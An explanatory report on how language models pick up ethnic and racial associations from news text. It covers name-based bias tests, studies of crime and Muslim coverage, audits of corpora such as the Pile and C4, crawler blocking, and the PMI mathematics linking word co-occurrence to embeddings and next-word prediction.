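# Ethnic and racial bias that language models learn from news text

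## Background: language models, names and news text

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, including journalism. When news reports repeatedly place the names of some ethnic groups near words for crime, war and poverty, a model can learn that association. It may then continue a story differently for a character called Emily than for one called Lakisha. Researchers call such differences ethnic or racial bias. In *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021) reviewed 79 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They concluded that researchers who looked for racial bias in language systems had usually found it. Tracing the bias to news text is much harder, because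 models also learn from forum posts, novels and encyclopedia articles, which contain stereotypes too.

### Corpora, word vectors and prediction

A language model learns from a body of text called its corpus. According to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model Llama 3.1 405B learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and in English most tokens are roughly whole words.

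Programs represent words as lists of numbers called word vectors, or word embeddings. Training sets the numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The idea goes back to the distributional hypothesis, a theory from the 1950s which holds that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "difficult" and "hard". Someone who didn't know the word "difficult" but saw it next to words that also appear near "hard", such as "decisions", could guess that the two mean much the same. Training does not separate a word's meaning from the contexts it happens to appear in. If reporters mention a people mostly in stories about bombings, the vector for that people's name will end up near the vectors of other words from those stories.

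A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word *w* given the text so far, written *p*(*w* | context). In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with "your" and "that" lower down. To produce text, the program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and computes again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. In training, the program takes passages from the corpus and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word that actually comes next a little more probable. The model picks up both facts and habits of writing this way. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model repeatedly exposed to sentences in which the professor is "he" might come to associate professors only with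 men.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text across the whole corpus. A model that has only been pre-trained will continue any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and avoid unwanted answers. One part of this stage, instruction tuning, trains the model on hundreds of thousands of questions with their answers and other instructions. Another part adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer. The distinction between stages matters when tracing the source of a bias, because news text enters mainly in pre-training. A public chatbot has gone through both stages, so its answers are indirect evidence of what it learned from the corpus.

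### Names as signs of ethnicity

Texts often give a person's name but not their ethnicity. Names also suit experiments, because an experimenter can change only the name and attribute any change in the response to it. Economists used this method before computer scientists did. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with White-sounding names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American-sounding names needed to send about 15. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered other signals of race, such as membership of a minority organisation, but felt that these might convey more than race. The same design applied to a language model is a counterfactual test, in which the experimenter changes only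 the name or group in a text and checks whether the output changes.

The results then depend on the list of names. Bertrand and Mullainathan began with the birth certificates of all babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. For each first name, they divided its frequency in one racial group by its frequency in the other, and kept the names with the highest ratios. They then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive them as African-American names, even though the birth records showed that they were distinctively so.

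Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, observed that birth certificates leave out everyone born abroad, about 13% of the US population at the time, and used mortgage applications instead. Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023), in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, used the voter files of six Southern states, where voters report their own race when they register. They computed the share of bearers in each group for 136,000 first names and 338,000 surnames, but Hispanic and Asian Americans are badly under-represented in those states' rolls. In April 2026 the US Census Bureau published tables from the 2020 census, with 156,620 surnames and, for the first time, 53,616 first names. Each table covers about nine in ten Americans, but some groups are missing more often than others. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic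 Race Prediction*, matched the surnames against voters in Florida and North Carolina and found that 16 to 18% of Asian voters had a surname that was not in the table, compared with 6 to 11% of white voters. The Bureau lists only names that occur at least 100 times, and many immigrant surnames are rarer than that.

According to *ℓBISG* (2026), a method for estimating race from names, a useful list has names that are both common and distinctive. These two requirements conflict. In New York births from 1994 to 2012, Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 15 names that Black mothers had used more than 3,000 times. Only one of them, Isaiah, was more common among Black than among white mothers. By that standard, only 18.9% of Black children had a distinctively Black name. Mothers who are not Black also use names like Jamal and Keisha. Black mothers accounted for 80% of the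 Jamals and only 56% of the Keishas. A test built on Jamal and Keisha therefore covers a minority of Black Americans, along with a fair number of people who are not Black.

Names can signal social class as well as race. In the New York records, about 92% of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about 92% of those named Jabari. But 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had some college education, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'. When Gaddis asked several thousand people to guess race from names, they were less likely to identify the names favoured by educated Black mothers as Black. So a researcher who picks the names that readers most easily recognise as Black will tend to pick names from poorer families, and may then mistake a reaction to poverty for a reaction to race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this and found little relationship between mothers' education and callbacks,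 but their check doesn't cover every list of names used in later studies.

The largest set of ratings comes from Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, who collected more than 44,000 judgments of 600 full names. Respondents did not agree unanimously on the race or ethnicity of any name. Even Lakisha Jackson, the most recognisable Black name, was read as Black only 89% of the time. Respondents also inferred class and nationality from the names. They guessed lower incomes and less schooling for Black and Hispanic names, and thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens than people with White names.

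Methods that infer race from names leave out mixed identity almost entirely. The dictionaries of Rosenman and colleagues sort everyone into five exclusive groups, and a voter who is both Black and Hispanic counts as Hispanic only. Error rates also differ between groups. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) cite a test that compared the results of name-based tools with the self-descriptions of nearly 20,000 scholars. The tools misjudged Filipino, Black and Middle Eastern or North African people 55 to 75% of the time, and white, Chinese and Korean people less than 10% of the time. Gautam and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using names to infer individuals' identities.

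That objection is strong against labelling real people, but weaker against counterfactual tests, where the applicant is invented and only the response to the name matters. Even in these tests, a birth register can differ a good deal from what a model has learned about a name, because the register records who has the name and the model learns from the text around it. Most of the text containing a rare name may be about a few famous or notorious people.

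### Race, ethnicity, nationality and religion

Race is a classification of people by descent and visible features, which societies created, much of it under colonial rule. Ethnicity refers to a shared ancestry, language or way of life, nationality to membership of a state, and religion to a faith. These categories have distinct definitions but often overlap when applied to people. "Somali" may mean a citizen of Somalia, a member of the Somali people born in Kenya, or a Black American in Minneapolis whose parents came from Mogadishu. In each case, many readers will assume that the person is Muslim.

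Official categories do not settle what counts as race or ethnicity. The 2020 US census treated Hispanic as an ethnicity, yet Field and colleagues cite surveys in which two thirds of Hispanic people consider it part of their racial background. The census does not list Jewish as a race, while some NLP researchers class anti-Semitism as racism. People also change category. Kidane Gebremeskel, Meeks and colleagues (2026) report in *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* that 23% of those in the "Caribbean" and "African" groups of the British census did so between 1991 and 2001. Dutch statisticians long used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, a measure that does not identify the grandchildren of immigrants.

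Studies of language models share these difficulties. In *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT*, Ahn and Oh (2021) define ethnic bias as an over-generalised association of an ethnic group with particular, often negative attributes. They gave BERT, an early Google language model, sentences such as "People from … are …" and compared the country names it filled in. These names add another difficulty because each stands for both a state and its people, so Ahn and Oh had to treat national and ethnic bias together. Smaller peoples such as the Navajo appear too rarely in the corpora to be tested. The term "ethnic name" therefore has to cover personal names as well as the names of peoples and countries.

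The survey by Field and colleagues shows how narrow the evidence was in 2021. Their 79 papers came from an archive of about 6,200. Eleven of the 79 used ready-made lists of names, ten used explicit phrases such as "Black woman", and nine used one collection of tweets sorted by likely dialect. None of these sources records how people describe themselves. The most popular name list comes from a psychology experiment, published in 1998, in which researchers asked introductory students which names sounded Black or White. Later researchers dropped names that were too rare in their corpus, and those who then borrowed the shortened list did not mention the omissions. Field and colleagues found no paper that examined race in machine translation, and most of the work concerned English and the United States.

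### Association and harm

An association is a measurable tendency of a model to link a name or group with certain words, whether or not the link harms anyone. For example, a model might link "Finnish" with "sauna" or "Somali" with "pirate". The measurement alone cannot show which of these links will hurt somebody.

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, distinguish two kinds of harm, a division that has since become common. Allocational harm is unequal treatment in a decision, as when a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly between groups. Representational harm is demeaning or distorted portrayal of a group, including failure to acknowledge that it exists. According to *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), allocational harms often arise in employment, finance and housing, while representational harms affect what people believe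 about a group and therefore its standing in society. Representational harm often contributes to allocational harm, as *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes, but it can do damage even when no decision follows from it.

Blodgett and colleagues used this division to review 146 papers on bias in language systems. Thirty gave allocational harm as a motive, and four offered a technique for measuring or reducing allocational harm. Many of the rest measured stereotypes and then described a hypothetical use, such as a résumé filter, where they might cause harm. That concern is reasonable, but a hypothetical filter is not evidence that anyone lost a job.

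### From Google News to chatbots

In 2013 researchers at Google released word vectors for about three million words and phrases, learned from about 100 billion words of Google News. Other programmers used them as a ready-made component for several years. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 that these vectors reproduced gender stereotypes; the title of their paper begins "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". A year later Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and found that names associated with African Americans were closer to unpleasant words than European American names were. Their main vectors came from a general crawl of the web, so this result, the best known on race, is not about news alone. From 2018 fixed vectors were replaced by models such as BERT and GPT, which compute a new representation of each word from the sentence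 around it. ChatGPT brought a post-trained model to the general public at the end of 2022. Over this period training corpora grew from billions of words to trillions, and news, which had made up the whole of the Google News corpus, became one source among many.

### From news text to decision

A stereotype in a newspaper can affect somebody's life through a language model only if it passes from the news text into a training corpus, then into the model, its output and a decision based on that output. It can weaken, grow or disappear at each step. The people who assemble a corpus choose which articles to include and what other text to put with them. Training also introduces variation. Field and colleagues describe an experiment in which the associations of words like "racial" changed with the design of the model, and even between separate training runs of the same design. Post-training and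 the wording of the user's request then shape the output. Finally, a recruiter, a loan officer or another program may act on that output or ignore it.

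## How news text portrays ethnic groups, and how much of it models read

Researchers studied racial portrayals in the news long before anyone trained a language model on it. They usually use content analysis, in which coders record details from a sample of reports, such as the race of each suspect, and compare the totals with an outside measure, often arrest figures.

### Suspects in American crime news

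Dixon and Linz (2000), in *Overrepresentation and Underrepresentation of African Americans and Latinos as Lawbreakers*, sampled 116 news programmes that Los Angeles stations broadcast between October 1995 and June 1996. Ten trained students noted each perpetrator's race, from the footage where possible and otherwise from clues such as a surname. Dixon and Linz left out the O. J. Simpson case and compared the rest with arrests in Los Angeles and Orange counties. Relative to arrests, the stations overrepresented Black people as perpetrators and underrepresented Latinos. Black people made up 37% of perpetrators on screen and 21% of those arrested, or 44% and 25% for felonies. Latinos made up 29% of perpetrators on screen and 47% of those arrested. The programmes showed 69 Black perpetrators and 18 Black police officers, compared with 40 white perpetrators and 93 white officers.

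Arrests are an imperfect measure of offending because, as Dixon and Linz concede, they may reflect discrimination. If the police arrest Black people too readily, television news overstates Black people's share of offending by more than these figures suggest.

Over-representation of Black people as criminals is common in these studies, but it varies with the city and the decade. *The racial and ethnic typification of crime* (2002) found that three local stations in Orlando did not over-represent Black suspects relative to either arrests or the population. Dixon (2017), in *Good Guys Are Still Always in White*, returned to Los Angeles television and found that the share of Black perpetrators had become accurate by the 2008 to 2012 broadcasts. New York's coverage was closer to that of Los Angeles in the 1990s. A three-month count there by the watchdog group Media Matters, described in Columbia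 Journalism Review, found that 68% of murder suspects and 80% of theft suspects on local television were Black, compared with 54% and 55% of those arrested. The comparison is rough because the arrest figures covered four years. Nationally, a 2017 study of more than 800 news stories and opinion pieces, summarised in KTVU's *Do better*, found that Black people made up 37% of those represented as criminals and 26% of those arrested.

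Most of this evidence concerns television, where viewers can see a suspect's face. A language model has only the words, so it learns about a suspect's ethnicity from the name or from what the reporter chose to mention. Dixon and Linz cite one comparison that used newspaper text, which compared 2,782 *Los Angeles Times* stories about homicide with the 9,442 homicides in the county from 1990 to 1994. The newspaper under-reported Latino suspects, as well as Black and Latino victims.

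### The tone of articles about Muslims

The largest studies of newspaper text concern religion. In *Media portrayals of Muslims*, Bleich and van der Veen (2018) collected 853,839 articles, about 796 million words, that mentioned Muslims, Hindus, Jews or Catholics in 17 US newspapers between 1996 and 2015. They used a program to score each article's tone from lists of positive and negative words, then compared the scores with those of a representative set of articles. Most earlier work lacked this baseline. News is often negative whatever the subject, so a negative average for one group means little without a comparison.

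Articles mentioning Muslims were considerably more negative than both the baseline and articles on the other three groups. Stories about extremism and stories set abroad accounted for much of this. Tabloids were also more negative than broadsheets. But when Bleich and van der Veen controlled for all these factors, along with the date and the newspaper's politics, a gap remained between Muslims and every other group. In a later book, *Covering Muslims* (2021), they report that the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not make coverage more negative in the long run, and that newspapers in Britain, Canada and Australia follow the same pattern.

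Religion News Service (2019) reported on a further comparison, which included African Americans. Articles about Muslims averaged -0.7 on a scale where anything below -0.5 counted as clearly negative, while articles about Jews were neutral. About 92% of the articles on Muslims referred to a foreign place. If a model were trained on these newspapers, the word "Muslim" would appear in its training text mainly in foreign news, much of which covers wars and attacks, and seldom in stories about local Muslims' daily lives.

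### Crime and origin in German media

The journalism professor Thomas Hestermann has studied how German media report the origin of crime suspects since 2007. According to DW's *German media bias falsely inflates crime by foreigners* (2025), the latest round of his research covered 168 television reports and 330 newspaper articles on violent crime from January to April 2025. Logan reports in *German media disproportionately cover crimes where suspect is "foreign"* that about a quarter of the television reports and a third of the newspaper articles mentioned the suspect's origin. When they did, the suspect was foreign or had a recent migration background in 94.6% of cases on television and 90.8% in print, compared with 34.3% in police statistics. Suspects with roots in mainly Muslim countries made up 70% of those in the media and 15.8% of those in the police data.

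DW reports that the media mention foreign suspects about three times as often as their share in police figures would warrant. Hestermann has also used a measure that gives a much higher number. In 2021 media reports that gave a suspect's origin, foreign suspects outnumbered German ones by 7 to 1, while in the police figures Germans outnumbered foreigners by 2.27 to 1. Hestermann (2022) multiplied the two ratios to get a "distortion factor" of 15.9. Dividing foreigners' share in the media reports (87.5%) by their share in the police figures (30.6%) gives 2.9 for the same data. Both calculations are correct, but comparing headline figures from different years requires knowing which formula produced each.

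In *When "Overrepresentation" Is a Statistical Illusion*, Loecher argues that these numbers don't establish unfair reporting. National media pick rare and shocking crimes, such as attacks on random victims in public. If foreigners commit a larger share of those than of ordinary assaults, they will appear more often even when editors treat everyone alike. A fair test would compare crimes of similar severity and with similar numbers of victims. Loecher also objects to counting only the reports that mention origin. Editors mention it when they think it matters, as in a story about terrorism or migration policy, so counting only those reports partly determines the result.

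Both points are strong criticisms of a verdict on German editors. Hestermann cites two car attacks, in Munich and Mannheim, and notes that the one with the Afghan suspect received twice as many mentions, but a single pair of events cannot answer these criticisms. The second objection mostly fails, however, when the articles are used to train a language model. A model learns little about any origin from an article that omits the suspect's, except what the name reveals. It can link "Afghan" with "attack" through the articles that state the origin, and in those the suspect is foreign nine times out of ten, whatever the editor's reasons were.

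Some of the selection may happen before a journalist writes anything. Elshehawy, Frey and colleagues (2025) argue that the German police disclose suspects' ethnicity or nationality more often when immigration is a prominent issue, to appear transparent.

### Accurate articles and a skewed corpus

News text can give a biased picture of an ethnic group even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a newspaper archive holds 100,000 articles, of which 5,000 are about crime. Group A appears in 10,000 articles, including 500 about crime. Group B appears in only 500 articles, but 100 of them are about crime.

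| | Articles naming the group | Of these, about crime | Crime share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Group B | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Whole archive | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% |

B has a fifth as many crime articles as A, but crime makes up 20% of the articles about B and only 5% of those about A. The rate for the whole archive is also 5%, so an article about A is as likely as the average article to concern crime, while one about B is four times as likely. A program that learns to predict words can use this pattern. Every article may be true, so withdrawing or correcting articles would not be the remedy. To bring B's share down to 5%, the newspaper would have to publish another 1,500 articles about B that had nothing to do with crime.

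Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias*, sorted 441,321 articles published by the *New York Times* and Fox News between 2012 and 2022 by topic and by racial group. The percentages below are shares of the articles on a topic, not of the articles about a group. Of the articles on terrorism, 93.6% in the *Times* and 95.4% at Fox concerned Middle Eastern people. About half of Fox's articles on poverty concerned Black people. More than 60% of Fox's articles on disease concerned Asians, against 34.7% in the *Times*. The association between Asians and disease coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic.

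These figures give each group's share of the coverage of a topic. In the imaginary archive, the same calculation gives A 10% of the crime articles and B only 2%, so A would look like the more criminal group. This share is relevant when a model must supply a nationality for a story about terrorism. When it must supply a story about a given nationality, the relevant figure is the topic's share of everything written about that group. For Middle Eastern people and terrorism, that share could be far below 95%.

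Ibrahim and colleagues also used GPT-4 to identify a victim and a perpetrator in each article that had both. Where the victim was Black, the perpetrator was White in 92% of the *Times* articles and 76% of the Fox articles. The study's examples include coverage of the killing of George Floyd and of the Charleston church shooting. Much of the violence near the word "Black" in these two outlets is therefore violence against Black people, which a count of neighbouring words would not distinguish from violence by Black people.

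Language models assigned the labels in this study, which is a weakness because a model that already linked the Middle East with terrorism might inflate the 95% figure. Human coders checked samples and agreed with the label for racial group 73% of the time and the label for the victim 71% of the time. The 95% is better read as "nearly all" than as an exact share.

### How much news a corpus contains

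How much of such text reaches a model depends on the data recipe, meaning the sources, filters and proportions used to build its training corpus. The Google News word vectors were trained only on news, while general-purpose models rely far more on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. Filtered versions of Common Crawl supplied over 80% of the corpora of GPT-3 and of Meta's Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). News in these corpora is unlabeled and mixed with pages from shops, forums and companies.

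The Pile, an 825-gibibyte corpus from the research group EleutherAI, is unusually well documented. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) lists 22 components, including medical papers (14.4%), books (12.1% from the largest collection) and court opinions (6.1%). None is a news collection. News comes mainly from two sets of web pages: a filtered portion of Common Crawl (18.1% of the corpus) and pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted up (10%). Ordinary news articles therefore make up at most roughly 28% of the corpus, and the real share must be well below that because both sets also contain every other kind of web page.

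C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, consists of 156 billion tokens filtered from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) ranks its websites by how much text they contributed. Google's patent site came first, and the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and Al Jazeera were among the top 25. The paper also estimates that just over half of the pages were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures exaggerate the imbalance because websites often use servers abroad. Even so, foreign writers probably produced much of what C4 contains about Nigerians.

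More recent figures cover FineWeb, an English corpus that the company Hugging Face builds from Common Crawl and updates with each release. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched its text with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. Outlets with a high grade for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the tokens in the 2020 release and 0.26% in the 2025 release. News as a whole has a larger share, because these percentages exclude outlets with a lower grade or none. Even a small share of a very large corpus can be a lot of text. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.26% would be 39 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion words in the old Google News set.

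### What audits of the Pile and C4 found

Researchers have directly examined ethnic associations in two of these corpora. Gao and colleagues counted which words occurred in the same sentence as phrases such as "black man" or "white woman" in the Pile. They used phrases because "black" and "white" alone usually refer to colours. They then averaged the sentiment of the neighbouring words, using a dictionary that grades words as positive or negative. "Black" had the lowest average, at -0.15. "Hispanic/latino" had the highest, narrowly ahead of "asian", and "white" came third. The four words most characteristic of "black" were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary".

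All the groups had negative averages. Gao and colleagues suspected that news reports were the reason, because journalists often describe a suspect as, for example, an "asian man". That is a plausible explanation for why such phrases appear near negative words, but it doesn't explain why the average was lowest for Black people, and Gao and colleagues did not test it by separating news from the rest of the corpus. Some words on the list, such as "criminal" and "scary", fit the stereotype, but "unarmed" probably comes from reports about Black people whom the police had shot, and "civil" from writing about civil rights.

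In their audit of C4, Dodge and colleagues first tested UnifiedQA, which is built on a Google model trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that each named people from two of 15 ethnic groups. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman take classes together, and the model must pick which was a bad driver. A companion question asks about something favourable. The model's answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab" more strongly than most other groups.

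Dodge and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in C4. They took every paragraph containing "Jewish" or "Arab" and counted the positive and negative words around it. Across the whole corpus, 73.2% of these words were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in articles from the *New York Times*, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera.

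This is some of the most direct evidence on how a text's source affects the associations in it, and it does not support blaming news in general. One large American newspaper had a smaller gap than the corpus as a whole, so other text in the corpus must have had a larger one. An outlet based in the Arab world had no gap. However, the evidence is limited to one pair of groups and two outlets, and it shows only that the model and its corpus are biased in the same direction. UnifiedQA also learned from sets of questions and answers. To establish that C4 caused the model's bias, someone would have to train models on different text and compare them.

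The choice of words can reverse the ranking. Gao and colleagues found that the noun "Jew" had the lowest sentiment of any religious term they tested in the Pile, perhaps because people have long used the word as an insult. The adjective "Jewish" scored well for sentiment in C4.

Filters also change the associations in the training text. C4 excludes every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and other "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues found that this removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English and of text about minorities. If a filter removes ordinary writing about a group but leaves the crime reports, crime makes up a larger share of the remaining text about that group.

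### Crawler blocking and licences

Since 2023 publishers have had more say over which models are trained on their articles. A website can use a file called robots.txt to specify which pages crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may fetch. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would follow these instructions, and many publishers soon blocked it. Publishers have to block each company separately. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists ClaudeBot for Anthropic, Meta-ExternalAgent for Meta and Bytespider for ByteDance, as well as Google-Extended, a setting that controls whether Google may train its Gemini models on a site's content. Compliance is voluntary, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the instructions.

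In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets and found that 34.2% blocked GPTBot, compared with 10.6% of the million most visited websites. The outlets that blocked it differed systematically from those that didn't.

| Media Bias/Fact Check rating | Share of outlets blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
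| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Licensing deals can also give AI companies access to different newspapers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* all allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, and they attribute such exceptions to licences. Two companies may therefore have trained their models on different newspapers, including different accounts of the same crime. Access to an article doesn't mean a company used it in pre-training, because the company may also fetch articles to answer users' questions about the news.

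Blocking a crawler does not remove the pages it has already collected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb-Edu, a selection of the more educational pages in FineWeb, and found that over 20% of the text gathered before 2024 came from pages that sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Developers who use the older releases still get that text. Blocking therefore mainly reduces the supply of recent news, so a model may be trained on much of a newspaper's coverage from 2019 but hardly any from 2025.

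FineWeb's share of high-factual news fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, which fits this account, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the shifts they observed. The share from strongly partisan websites grew over the same years. The paper's estimates of that growth range from 12% to 55%, depending on the periods and sites compared, so only the direction is reliable.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti drew five million sentences each from left-partisan, right-partisan and balanced sites in the newest release. They looked for words that shared a sentence with a given term more often on partisan sites than on balanced ones. On the right, "immigrant" appeared more often with "illegal", "border" and "Trump"; on the left, with "Republicans", "border" and "detention". "Muslim" appeared more often with "Islamic", "world" and "Brotherhood" on the right, and with "Hindu", "United" and "Americans"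 on the left. A corpus that loses balanced outlets and keeps partisan ones will shift towards these pairings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not train models on the old and new releases, so the effect on a model's output remains a conjecture. The C4 audit gives it some support, since the gap between "Jewish" and "Arab" was smaller in the *New York Times* than in the corpus as a whole. If other outlets with high factual ratings also have a smaller gap, their withdrawal would widen the gap in the remaining text.

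## How training turns news text into associations with names

A training program receives its corpus as one long string of words. The string doesn't show which sentences state facts about a people and which are there because an editor chose to run a crime story, so the program can learn only from the pattern of words. In the imaginary archive of 100,000 articles, 5% of the articles naming group A and 20% of those naming group B were about crime. That difference alone can lead a model to associate group B with crime more strongly than group A.

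### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words co-occur than they would by chance. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, credit Church and Hanks with introducing it to language processing. For two words *x* and *y*,

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ P(*x*, *y*) / ( P(*x*) · P(*y*) ) ]

Here P(*x*) is the share of articles that contain *x*, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both words. If the words appear independently of each other, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the logarithm is 0. Each doubling of the fraction adds 1 to the logarithm.

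| | P(group) | P(crime) | Both, by chance | Both, in the archive | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 | log₂(1) = 0 |
| Group B | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.00025 | 0.001 | 4 | log₂(4) = 2 |

Group B would appear in 25 crime articles by chance, but it appears in 100. PMI is the same whichever word the calculation starts from. Crime articles make up 20% of the articles that mention B and 5% of the archive, while B appears in 2% of the crime articles and 0.5% of the archive. Both comparisons give a ratio of 4. Using PMI therefore avoids the mistake of judging A the more criminal group because it appears in more of the crime articles. But like any count of neighbouring words, PMI does not distinguish suspects from victims.

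Small counts make PMI erratic. Suppose a name occurs in only 20 articles, of which we would expect one to be about crime by chance. If a newspaper covers one man's trial in four articles, his name gets a PMI of 2 with crime, as high as group B's, from a twenty-fifth of the evidence. If no crime article contains the name, its PMI with crime is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg describe two common repairs. One adds a small invented count to every pair. The other replaces all negative values with zero, because people easily think of positive links, such as "Canada" and "snow", and rarely of negative ones, such as "Canada" and "desert". But if newspapers rarely mention an ethnic group in stories about science, the group's name has a negative PMI with "scientist", and the second repair discards that information.

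### From counts to vectors

Word2vec, the Google program behind the Google News vectors, produces vectors that encode a table of PMI values without ever computing the table. The version that Levy and Goldberg analysed moves through the corpus and pairs each word with the few words on either side of it. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the centre word and one for when it is a neighbour. For each pair, the program multiplies the centre word's vector **w** by the neighbour's vector **c**, entry by entry, and adds the results to get the dot product **w**·**c**. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) then turns that number into a probability that the pair came from the corpus.

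For each real pair, the program also makes *k* false ones by drawing neighbours at random. It adjusts the vectors to raise the probability for real pairs and lower it for false ones, which amounts to maximising

log σ(**w**·**c**) + *k* · E[ log σ(−**w**·**c**′) ]

where **c**′ is the vector of a random neighbour and E stands for the average over random draws.

The archive shows where this leads. Treat each article as one pair of a group and a topic, and set *k* to 1. The pair "B, crime" then turns up 100 times as a real pair and about 25 times as a false one. The best the program can do is give it a probability of 100/125, or 0.8, and σ returns 0.8 when the dot product is 1.39. That is the natural logarithm of 4, the same quantity as a PMI of 2 in base-2 logarithms. "A, crime" turns up 500 times as a real pair and about 500 times as a false one, so its probability is 0.5 and its dot product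 is 0. Levy and Goldberg proved the general result:

**w**·**c** = PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*

A larger *k* lowers every dot product by the same amount and leaves the gap between A and B as it was.

The equation holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every value independently. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 terms. With five false pairs for each real one, vectors of 100 numbers missed the best possible value of the objective by 39%, and vectors of 1,000 numbers missed it by 7%. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) explains that training approximately minimises the squared gap between each pair's dot product and its shifted PMI, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. Vectors therefore reproduce the corpus more closely for common names than for rare ones.

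Short vectors also make the program generalise, because it cannot store every pair separately. The vector for group B's name can end up close to the vector for "gang" even if no article contains both words, as long as each often occurs near words like "police" and "court". In practice the method reliably brings similar words together, though Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that it does.

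GloVe, the other widely used program of that period, starts by counting. Stanford NLP, the research group that released it, explains that a single pass through the corpus fills a table of co-occurrences, and that training then works from the table. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) describes the result as a factorisation of the logarithms of the counts, which means that the program looks for vectors whose dot products reproduce the table. GloVe also learns one extra number *b* for each word, so that

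**w**·**c** + *b*(*w*) + *b*(*c*) ≈ log(count of *w* with *c*)

The counts alone would link A more strongly with crime, since A has 500 crime articles and B has 100, but the extra numbers can account for how common each word is overall. If they account for it completely, the vectors represent only the PMI, which is again 0 for A and 1.39 for B. Training isn't guaranteed to produce exactly those values, so GloVe's link to PMI is looser than word2vec's.

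### How next-word prediction rewards the same pattern

Training teaches a modern language model to predict the next word, rather than to count pairs or fit a table. At each position in the text, the model receives a penalty of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The lower that probability, the larger the penalty.

Imagine a very simple model that has read only a group's name and must predict whether the article is about crime. If it ignores the name, its best guess is always 5%, the rate for the whole archive. In articles about B that guess costs 0.92 bits on average, a bit being the unit of these base-2 penalties:

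0.2 × (−log₂ 0.05) + 0.8 × (−log₂ 0.95) ≈ 0.92

If the model raises its predicted probability to 20% whenever B's name appears, the average penalty falls to 0.72 bits. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty, so it will push the model towards using the name. Using A's name would not reduce the penalty, because 5% is already the right probability. For B, the log probability changes by log₂ 0.20 − log₂ 0.05 = 2, which is the PMI of B and crime.

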